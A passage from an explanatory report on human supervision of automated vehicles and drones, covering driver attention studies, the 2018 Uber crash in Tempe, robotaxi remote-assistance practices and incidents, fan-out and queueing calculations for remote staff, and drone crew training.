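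On days when drivers could choose whether to use the automation, they showed more fatigue and fidgeting with it on than with it off. But with it on, neither was significantly higher than on days when automation was forbidden. This is probably because drivers chose to drive by hand when traffic or weather was demanding, and demanding conditions keep drivers alert. Comparing automation only with freely chosen manual driving may therefore make the effects of easy driving conditions look like effects of the automation.

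The same comparison gave a similar result for distracting activities overall. Drivers did more of them with the automation on than when they had chosen to drive by hand, but not significantly more than on days when they were forbidden to use it. These activities increased over the weeks whether or not the automation was on, so part of the increase may have come from people getting comfortable in a borrowed car. Some of the change IIHS measured could have the same cause, although its Volvo drivers were also more distracted with the system on than when driving by hand.

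Less reassuringly, the drivers in Utah who received warnings about their hands or eyes received them more often as the weeks passed. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reports that drivers may at first have paid more attention with the automation on than when driving by hand, judging by their responses to a signal. After six weeks, their attention with the automation on had dropped on the easier stretch of road. New users may watch an unfamiliar system closely and relax once they trust it. This explanation fits most of these studies better than the idea that automation makes people sleepy, and it suggests that tests on first-time users will miss part of the problem.

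### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, which was meant to drive the whole route by itself. A 44-year-old safety driver, whom the NTSB calls the operator, was supervising it. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

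| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; does not predict that she will cross the car's path | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Still looking down |
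| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency; holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

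The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. According to phone records, she was streaming a television show, although she told investigators that she had been attending to the system's own screen. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and looked down there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

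A rough calculation supports that judgement. At 45 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before braking. Stopping takes another 22 metres at the 9 metres per second squared that police calculated for that car and road. To stop in time, the driver would have had to respond to the pedestrian about 2.7 seconds before the impact. The pedestrian becomes visible on the car's video only about two seconds before it, but investigators who visited at the same time of night could see much farther than the video suggests. Even late braking would have given the pedestrian more time to walk clear.

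Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring is relevant because the car had been on public roads for almost 39 minutes. But it can't fully explain the operator's distraction, since her longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came more than 23 minutes before the crash. She had also driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and people often stop watching a machine that has long worked well. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of such complacency.

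Uber's oversight made the operator's distraction more likely and harder to catch. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while General Motors' Cruise still used two (Fortune, 2019). The remaining operator had more to do and no colleague who might have objected to the phone. Uber could review video of its operators but rarely did, and its test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed weak risk assessment, weak oversight and the lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that the pedestrian, who had drugs in her system, had crossed outside a crosswalk.

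The system's design contributed to the collision in several ways. It made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. When it finally detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It relied on the operator to act during that second without alerting her to the emergency. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely.

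Volvo had also fitted its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars could interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The benefit may have been smaller in reality, since the simulation assumed perfect sensors and was run by the company that made the brakes. But the NTSB agreed that switching the system off had removed a layer of protection.

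There is little sign that driving skill mattered. The NTSB ruled out the operator's licensing, experience and knowledge of the system as factors. She had completed three weeks of training and later refresher classes. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took manual control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. She missed the later failure, which came without an alert.

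Investigators did not test how well she could brake or swerve in an emergency, so her skills could have faded unnoticed during nine months of supervising. Any such loss would have made little difference that night. She turned the wheel about a second after looking up, which is not slow. When she looked up, the car was less than 20 metres from the pedestrian and would have needed about 20 metres to stop, even if she had braked fully at that instant.

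## How remote staff help driverless cars

Unlike a safety driver, who is supposed to watch the road throughout a trip, a remote assistant usually first sees a street when a car's request for help appears on a screen. The assistant answers within seconds and then helps another car, perhaps in another city. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about this work to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and all seven replied. The companies had an interest in reassuring him, but their letters, such as Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), describe the job in some detail.

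### From the request to the answer

If something blocks a Waymo car's lane and its software can't reliably work out how to get past, the car sends a request to a shared pool of remote agents. The system assigns the request to an agent who is free and has passed the company's test for that type of request. The agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras and answers a question, approves a plan or suggests a path. At Zoox, the screen also shows what the software has detected and what it plans to do next.

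The car's software can delay acting on a remote agent's answer or reject it. In one example from Waymo's letter, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that path. When the road was clear, the car reversed to make room. The agent then proposed rejoining the lane, and the car did so. If nobody can solve a problem remotely, the car stays stopped until someone reaches it.

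Waymo says the average request takes "a matter of seconds", including the agent's thinking time. Its cars also send requests as an extra check when they could confidently proceed. The software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies, so an agent may judge many scenes without affecting what the car does.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and half in two cities in the Philippines. Their simplest tasks are checking whether a car is occupied or needs cleaning. A senior group, the Event Response Team, works only in the United States. It responds to collisions, talks to passengers and police, arranges towing and collects data for reports to regulators.

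### Advising and driving

Waymo has told its critics that its remote staff advise the cars and do not drive them. It says it has never used remote drivers and that its agents do not watch cars in case one needs help. However, it has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a member of the Event Response Team can move it forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the way. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training, so the staff's skill with it depended entirely on that training.

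Tesla's remote staff usually help a car by sending it a command, such as a new route or a short nudge forward or back. According to Tesla's letter, as a last resort they may take direct control of a car that is moving at no more than 2 mph, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this is rare and avoids having to wait for someone to come and move the car.

Remote drivers have crashed Tesla's automated cars at least three times. In July 2025 a car in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that neither car had passengers. The third crash was in Houston, according to Electrek (2026), which counted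 22 crash reports for Tesla's automated cars. Three out of 22 is a high share for something Tesla's staff rarely do, but they take over in awkward places where the software has already failed, and Tesla has not disclosed how often they do so without crashing.

Latency makes remote driving harder because it affects the driver twice. The picture is already old when it arrives, and the driver's command then takes time to reach the car. If information takes L seconds each way and the car is moving at speed v, the car travels

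v × 2L

before even an instant reaction has any effect. With a delay of 0.15 seconds each way, that is about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 6 metres at 45 mph. The driver's own reaction time adds more. Tesla's speed limit therefore reduces the effect of latency as well as the force of a crash. It can't give the driver a wider view or the feel of a wheel touching the kerb.

### What the companies told Markey

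All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. May Mobility argued that such figures could mislead because companies measure them differently. Waymo called them trade secrets. A raw count would be hard to interpret, but Markey also asked for a more informative figure, the proportion of sessions that changed a car's driving plan, and no company provided it.

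Waymo's staffing figures set an upper limit on how much time its remote agents could spend on each trip. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week. Waymo was then providing about 400,000 trips a week, so agents could spend an average of at most 1.8 minutes on each trip, and less once their waiting time and other duties are subtracted. The cars drove about 10 miles for every trip, so 70 people could not have been secretly driving them all. But 1.8 minutes is enough for several short answers, so the limit does not show whether a typical trip involves five requests or none.

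The table draws on the letters and on figures that the companies later sent to Markey's staff. Delays are one-way and in milliseconds.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Delay | Training before live work | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, assessment | No interval given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140; worst case 500 | Multi-day course, simulation, closed roads, supervised public roads | Simulations of sessions that staff could have handled better |
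| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work | "Regular", no interval given |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | Qualification programme | No interval given |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Classroom, behind the wheel, simulated cases | Coaching when an audit finds a gap |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | Lectures, shadowing, replays of real events, a test for each type of request | Recertification every six months |
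| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 | Programme that follows California's rules | When tools or service areas change |

Markey's report treats the variation in delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no one has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines matters little when the car is stopped and the agent takes several seconds to answer. It would matter more if a moving car depended on the reply, but the companies say their cars do not need a reply to avoid a collision.

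Waymo is the only company that gives a fixed interval for refresher training, which is every six months. That may be more often than agents need for questions they answer every day, but not often enough for a type of request that comes up once a year. None of the companies reported testing how much their staff forget between sessions. In 2025, Waymo paid the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance. Waymo says the auditors checked its training and whether it followed industry guidance. It has not given a figure for how often its agents answer incorrectly.

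### The wrong answer in Austin

The companies told Markey that their cars would reject unsafe advice. In the school-bus incident of 12 January 2026, however, the Waymo car drove on after an agent in Michigan wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. The incident happened in daylight and clear weather, and the NTSB found that the car had been the first vehicle to stop.

A car can check a suggested path against what its sensors detect, which is why the cyclist in Waymo's example was safe. The answer to a factual question is much harder to check, because the software asked the question when it could not settle the matter alone. In the incident, a check for obstacles would not have helped either if nobody was in the car's way. The incident shows that the companies' assurance is too broad, but not that the car would have followed any advice, since it might still have braked for a child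 who stepped out.

The software could still have given the agent's answer less weight. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance of a loading school bus in each of 1,000 scenes, and agents are right 98% of the time. About 900 of the scenes contain such a bus, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 18 of them. In the other 100, agents correctly answer "No" 98 times. About 16% of the "No" answers, 18 out of 116, are therefore wrong. When the software already has strong evidence of a bus, a "No" from even a very accurate agent is not enough reason to drive on. A second "No" would reduce the risk to less than 1% if the two agents' mistakes were independent, but the same poor picture could mislead both.

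Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or received an outdated picture, but neither seems likely. The agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo's typical delay within the United States is far too short to explain missing a bus that had been standing there while four cars went past. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too quickly. The NTSB's preliminary account does not describe what was on the agent's screen.

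Waymo's software had made a similar mistake on its own. Waymo told NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars which had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again too soon. Waymo had finished updating the cars by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident in Austin. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of these, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

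On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the school bus incidents it had counted happened after the company's software fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what share involved a mistake by a remote agent. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behavior around school buses and had received no citations since March.

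The NTSB is still investigating. It has also looked into a Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### When many cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent remote staff more confirmation requests than they could handle. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it began operating. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

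Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, or nearly two per car, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The car eventually drove on after 96% of these stops. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA's summary mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops. Waymo has not disclosed how long the stops lasted.

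The backlog also delayed people who needed Waymo's help urgently. The city's emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters had to move another car on their way to the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., but reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. because cars already stuck still had to be cleared.

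SFMTA cautions that it is hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. Emergency calls were 40% above average that day, and most were unrelated to robotaxis. But the city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars in ten hours, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city had also struggled to get an effective response from the hotline during an emergency that June.

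Waymo later apologised, gave its hotline staff more training and began sorting problems by urgency. At a hearing in March 2026 it declined to tell the city how many remote staff it had for each car. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Waymo can now notify its cars of a widespread power cut so that they don't need to contact an agent at dark signals. This should prevent the same backlog, but agents will get less practice with dark signals. The requests that still reach them in the next power cut may be the difficult ones, such as a junction where a police officer is directing traffic by hand.

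### What an assistant needs to know

The companies generally require a driving licence, partly to screen applicants. Aurora says the requirement lets it check driving records and exclude people with serious offences. Waymo wants five years with a clean record and also tests colour vision and spatial recognition. May Mobility strongly prefers people who have worked with automated vehicles and have a related degree, while Tesla looks for experience in ride-hailing or other work in vehicles. These differences suggest that the industry has not agreed on what makes a good assistant.

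Motional makes an exception for a few staff who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability. It evidently believes that people can judge traffic without being able to drive, which is reasonable if they only give advice. Familiarity with traffic is more useful than driving skill for this work, because an assistant has to recognise that a van with its hazard lights on will stay put, or that a pedestrian is waiting to cross. People can learn some of this as pedestrians, cyclists or passengers.

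Remote staff also need to know local road rules. Markey objects that agents in the Philippines have not passed an American driving test. Waymo says it teaches them the road rules of the places where its cars operate. A driver from a country where school buses have no stop arms would need to learn what they mean, and it is reasonable to ask for evidence that agents remember what they are taught. But the one wrong answer that the NTSB has described in detail came from the United States, so a US licence does not guarantee a correct answer.

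Driving experience also doesn't prepare assistants for much of the job. A driver approaching a junction has several seconds to build up a picture of who is going where. An assistant joins when the car has already stopped, sees only what the cameras show and cannot lean forward to look round a lorry. Assistants therefore start every request without that picture, however skilled they are, and more driving practice won't change this. A replay of the last ten seconds might help.

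Skill decay is probably a minor problem for routine requests, because agents answer them throughout a shift, but practice is less valuable without feedback. If a car resolves a situation before the agent's reply arrives, an agent who was wrong may never find out. Waymo's team leads review a sample of answers in monthly coaching sessions, which should catch some of these mistakes. The company measures agents on both speed and accuracy, and could encourage haste if it gave speed too much weight.

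The mix of requests also changes. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's requests concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026, according to Motional's letter, better software had cut that share to about 6%. The company also uses its agents' answers to train the software, so the agents help eliminate the requests they know best. Someone with four years' experience may have practised mostly on a problem that has nearly disappeared. Researchers could find out which experience matters by showing recorded requests to taxi drivers, newly trained assistants and people who do not drive, and comparing how often each group answers correctly.

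Long, quiet shifts could make remote staff slow to respond even if they have kept their skills. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, and may spend much of a night waiting if its lorries rarely need help. May Mobility's assistants work less than eight hours and get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

### Less skilled than a taxi driver?

A taxi driver steers, watches for hazards, navigates, and deals with passengers and the aftermath of a crash. Robotaxi companies divide this work between software and several groups of people. A Waymo agent who checks whether a car is clean has a much narrower job than a taxi driver, so the job has been deskilled. The Event Response Team's work is harder to rank by skill, because its members do not drive through traffic but may have to calm a passenger, brief the police and arrange a tow remotely.

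Remote driving keeps more of a taxi driver's work but makes some of it harder, because the driver must steer with a delay and without feeling the car move. Even a good taxi driver would have to learn to do this. Tesla's staff train behind the wheel and in simulated cases, but they seldom drive remotely on real roads.

Some drivers move into the new jobs. Aurora has retrained former vehicle operators, who hold commercial licences, as remote assistants. But there are far fewer of these jobs than driving jobs. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time workers at 40 hours a week. If a taxi driver completes two trips an hour, Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips would take about 5,000 full-time drivers. Waymo points out that it also creates work for mechanics, electricians, cleaners and test drivers, though of these only the test drivers need to drive well. About half of its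 remote assistance jobs are in the Philippines.

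## How many vehicles one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of vehicles or drones that one person can supervise at once. It affects what supervision costs, how long a stuck vehicle waits, and how much practice each supervisor gets. In February 2026 Waymo had about 43 cars for every remote agent on duty, while the driver of a partly automated car supervises one.

### The basic formula

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, gives the example of a simple robot that travels in whatever direction the user sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. Its neglect time (NT) is how long it keeps making acceptable progress without attention. Its interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to work out the problem and get the robot going again.

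One full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the robot needs the person for IT of it. Each robot therefore takes up this share of the person's time:

IT / (NT + IT)

Dividing the person's whole time by that share gives the fan-out:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a vehicle runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out, or number of vehicles one person can supervise, is 9/1 + 1 = 10. A remote driver has to steer continuously, so the time the vehicle can run alone is close to zero and the fan-out is 1.

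A high fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once, doesn't prove that the robots are capable. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down also raises NT, the time it can be left alone, because it takes longer to reach an obstacle such as a tree. A more capable robot may run longer on its own but need such detailed instructions that the person saves no time.

The formula also gives a maximum that nobody should expect to reach. Ten vehicles would keep the person busy every second, and each would have to need help just as the person finished helping the last one. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would reduce the ten vehicles to seven.

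### Waiting, noticing and catching up

Cummings and Mitchell add the time a vehicle spends waiting, WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the vehicle in the example waits for one minute on average, the fan-out falls from 10 to 9/2 + 1 = 5.5. Operators also need time to understand the new scene when they switch vehicles, and this time counts as part of IT. If it adds half a minute, the fan-out falls further, to 9/2.5 + 1 = 4.6.

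Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with 12 people, mostly military officers or trainees, who each supervised four simulated military drones. The drones flew themselves, but the operators had to revise their plans seven times in one half-hour session and 13 times in another. Adding the waiting time cut the predicted fan-out in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four planning displays people used. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

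Problems that operators hadn't noticed accounted for 63% of the delay in the easier session and 72% in the busier one. One display suggested ways to avoid upcoming busy periods, and people became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. They had finished their training just before the test, so they had not had time to lose any skill.

Operators also have to judge how long they can leave a machine alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work unattended from how long its operator thinks it can. In the study, the older formulas overestimated fan-out, and people fell further short of the maximum the more their estimate differed from the robot's real ability. Operators waste attention if they check too often and leave robots idle if they check too rarely. This judgement is a cognitive skill that a software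 update could make outdated, even in someone who practises every day.

### Experiments with several drones or cars

In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections through a headset that showed a three-dimensional miniature of the site. Each pilot did three seven-minute missions, one each with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilot what was happening.

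| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |

As the number of drones rose from five to ten, the pilots' awareness of them dropped sharply while the total work done kept rising. A company that measured only output would have missed the drop in awareness. Output per drone was lower at 15, but this may not be a sign of overload, because the site had only 532 points, an average of at most 35.5 for each drone.

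Olsen and Wood's version of the formula, in *Fan-out*, replaces neglect time with the time a robot stays active. It gave a limit of 10.6 drones. Xu and colleagues treat this as an upper bound and consider five to ten more practical, because real flights have delays and poor video that the simulation left out. That range is a rough guide, since the study had only six pilots.

Larger fleets also changed how the pilots worked. With five drones, they intervened by hand more often and had time to improve the routes, while with 15 they relied more on the automation and mostly responded to alerts. Manual controls were always available, but the pilots had less time to use them with the larger fleet.

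For cars, the design of the screen can matter almost as much as the number of requests. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 people to guide between one and four simulated cars through motorway roadworks. All the cars sent their requests at once, and people had two minutes to help them. Average workload on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four. Workload averaged 6.1 when people chose from paths the car suggested, but 9.7 when they had to draw the path with a mouse. People also missed more requests as the number of cars rose, especially when drawing.

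The participants were new to the work, and the simulation had no latency, so four cars is not a general limit. The easier screen works only when the car can suggest a good path. When it can't, probably in the hardest cases, the assistant has to use the slower method.

One person can supervise far more vehicles when a single order can direct many of them. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes military exercises in which one commander directed a swarm of 100 ground robots and drones. The commander could order the swarm to survey a building, and software chose which robots to send. Other drones could automatically replace those with low batteries. Of 12,181 software estimates of the commander's workload, 3.2% indicated overload.

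This doesn't contradict the limit of about ten drones, because the basic formula assumes that each machine needs separate attention, whereas 100 robots in ten groups may need only ten sets of decisions. The study also had only two commanders, both trained members of the team that built the system. Robotaxis are less suited to group orders, because a car behind a delivery van and a car at a flooded junction need different instructions.

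The number of machines can also change suddenly. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to say what colour it was. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but after a jump of eight, people were less accurate than when the number had stayed the same. Their workload also stayed somewhat higher after a small decrease in the number of drones. Real software would usually detect a missing drone, but the experiment suggests that a supervisor's capacity depends partly on what they were doing a moment earlier.

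### When thousands of cars share their helpers

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) estimates that one remote supervisor could cover 18 to 66 automated vehicles if supervisors had to watch every motorway merge. The estimate assumes that the merges come one after another, without gaps or delays. In practice, merges bunch together, so a company needs spare staff.

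Suppose 3,000 active cars each need help once an hour, for one minute each time. Each car has a neglect time (NT) of 59 minutes and an interaction time (IT) of one minute, so the fan-out is 60 and the fleet keeps 3,000/60 = 50 people busy on average. With exactly 50 staff, a queue would build up whenever requests came slightly faster than usual, and there would be no spare capacity to clear it.

With 70 staff, each person is busy about 71% of the time. If requests from the cars arrive independently, queueing theory predicts that about one in 200 will be delayed, by an average of three seconds.

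This works because the staff share the requests. If each of the 70 assistants looked after their own 43 cars, they would be about as busy as before, but roughly two-thirds of requests would arrive while the car's assistant was occupied. The average wait would be about two minutes, even though other assistants were free.

Sharing helps much less when all the cars need help at once. If requests triple, 150 arrive each minute and the staff answer 70:

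150 − 70 = 80 more cars waiting each minute

80 × 10 = 800 cars waiting after ten minutes

A car that requests help at that point waits more than 11 minutes. Even if requests immediately return to normal, the staff can reduce the queue by only 20 a minute, so clearing it takes another 40 minutes. The real queue would be somewhat shorter, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests and some cars get moving again without help. The San Francisco power cut caused this kind of backlog.

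Smaller clusters of requests also affect how many people are needed. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw and Hampshire, 2019) studies how to staff a remote support centre for driverless vehicles when requests arrive in batches. In its example, if requests came in groups of ten, the cars would need more than 70 people about a tenth of the time. If requests came independently at the same average rate, they would need that many less than 1% of the time.

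In the most extreme case, a mass stop, no realistic level of staffing would be enough. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers one in which 147,000 vehicles might need a remote driver at the same time. It puts the number of remote drivers available in the United States at 19,072, or one for nearly eight vehicles. Cars therefore have to be able to wait safely without help, however skilled the staff are.

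Skill still affects how long requests wait on an ordinary day. If staff were out of practice and took 75 seconds per request, a team of 70 would be busy 89% of the time, and about a quarter of requests would wait. Most of those waits would be around ten seconds, but the team would have much less spare capacity for a surge than one in practice.

### The rates that companies keep private

Nobody outside the companies can put real numbers into this calculation for today's fleets, because the companies withheld their rates from Senator Markey's office.

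Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, disclosed more in 2023. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time, according to Gizmodo. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes the company as saying it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and answered more than 98% of requests within three seconds.

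If each car needs help 2% to 4% of the time, the basic formula gives a ceiling of 25 to 50 cars per person. At Cruise's actual staffing, assistants would have been busy between 30% and 80% of the time, depending on how many cars each one covered and how often those cars needed help. Cruise therefore kept well below the ceiling, as a company must if it wants assistants to respond quickly.

Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week in February 2026, or roughly 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. If they had sent a request for help every four to five miles, as Cruise's cars did, each agent would have received 68 to 85 requests an hour. The true number could be very different. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says only that better software has materially reduced requests per mile.

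### What happens to practice

A driver who watches one car gets less practice every time the software improves. A remote assistant may get as much as before, because the number of requests per assistant depends on the size of the fleet and the staff:

requests per assistant = requests per car × cars / assistants on duty

If each car asks half as often and the company halves its staff, every remaining assistant answers as many requests as before. The same happens if the company keeps its staff and doubles its fleet. Waymo says in its letter that it expects requests per mile to keep falling and will adjust its staffing accordingly.

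The number is only approximate, because a small team needs proportionally more spare people. The table compares the earlier example with a fleet whose cars need help a tenth as often, with both staffed to keep waits similarly rare.

| | Each car asks once an hour | Each car asks once in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants on duty for 3,000 cars | 70 | 12 |
| Requests per assistant | 43 an hour | 25 an hour |
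| Requests to a person watching one car | 1 an hour | 1 in ten hours |

Requests from each car fall by 90%, but requests per assistant fall by only about 40% if the company cuts its staff. If it keeps all 70 on duty in case of a power cut, each gets about four requests an hour, and their practice falls as steeply as the driver's. Staff kept mainly for emergencies will be the least practised unless the company gives them something else to work on.

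Pooling also lets each supervisor see rare situations much sooner. If a situation arises once per car in ten years, it happens about 300 times a year in a fleet of 3,000. Keeping 70 people on duty takes roughly 300 employees, so each would see the situation about once a year. Someone watching a single car would wait ten years on average.

One case a year may still be too little practice for a skill that fades within months, and if cases reach staff at random, about 37% of employees will see none in a given year. The company could instead send every case to 15 specialists, enough to keep three on duty at any time, and each would see about 20 a year. The other 285 employees would then get no practice, which would matter if many cars met the same situation at once.

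Answering requests can preserve an assistant's ability to read a street through cameras, recognise unusual situations and use the company's tools, but not hands-on driving skill. A company that also expects its assistants to drive remotely has to give them driving practice separately.

Assistants also get little practice at noticing hazards on their own, because the car has already stopped or asked a question. Even an assistant who answers 40 requests an hour may never practise catching the mistakes a car makes without asking for help.

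## Drone crews and the skills they keep or lose

The skill a drone crew needs depends partly on what the aircraft can do alone. A robotaxi that loses contact with its remote assistant can stop and wait, but a drone has to keep flying until something brings it down, and the pilot on the ground can't do that once the radio link fails.

| | Large military drone (MQ-9 Reaper) | Small first-person-view drone in Ukraine | Delivery drone |
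|---|---|---|---|
| Control of flight | Pilot, with an autopilot for much of the mission | Pilot with video goggles and two sticks; on some drones, software flies the final approach | Software |
| Navigation | Crew plans the route and changes it in flight | Mostly the pilot, from the video picture | Software follows a planned route |
| Decision to strike or deliver | Crew, under orders | Pilot picks the target | Customer places the order; software checks the drop point |
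| Lost link | Aircraft follows instructions that the crew set earlier | Drone usually misses or crashes, unless software can finish the approach | Software continues, returns or lands |

### Twenty people for one place in the sky

The Reaper is a propeller aircraft with a wingspan of about 20 metres, which the US Air Force uses for surveillance and air strikes. According to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, it has a crew of two, a pilot who flies it and a sensor operator who controls the cameras. A separate crew near the runway usually handles take-off and landing. After take-off, that crew passes control by satellite to the crew in the United States who fly the mission.

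The Air Force counts its capacity in "combat lines", each a near-continuous, 24-hour presence over one region. In 2015 it set a minimum of ten crews per line, according to GAO's follow-up report *Air Force*. That is 20 people, not counting launch crews and mechanics. Split among ten crews, the 168 hours in a week average about 17 hours at the controls for each crew. Planning, leave and training have to fit in the rest of the crew's time.

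Air Force drone units flew combat missions continuously from 2007 and had little time to train. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that GAO checked training records from seven units in 2015 and found that only 35% of the pilots had completed the training for all their missions. In 2017 the Air Force approved a policy of alternating combat with training periods, but it needed more people to carry it out. In September 2019 it was still 20% short of its authorised number of pilots, and it had so few instructors that officials temporarily shortened the initial course.

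These figures suggest a cause of skill loss that has little to do with automation. A pilot who spends years circling over the same region gets very little practice at anything else, whether or not an autopilot is holding the altitude. However, GAO did not test anyone's flying, so the figures don't show that skills faded.

### Landing by hand and by machine

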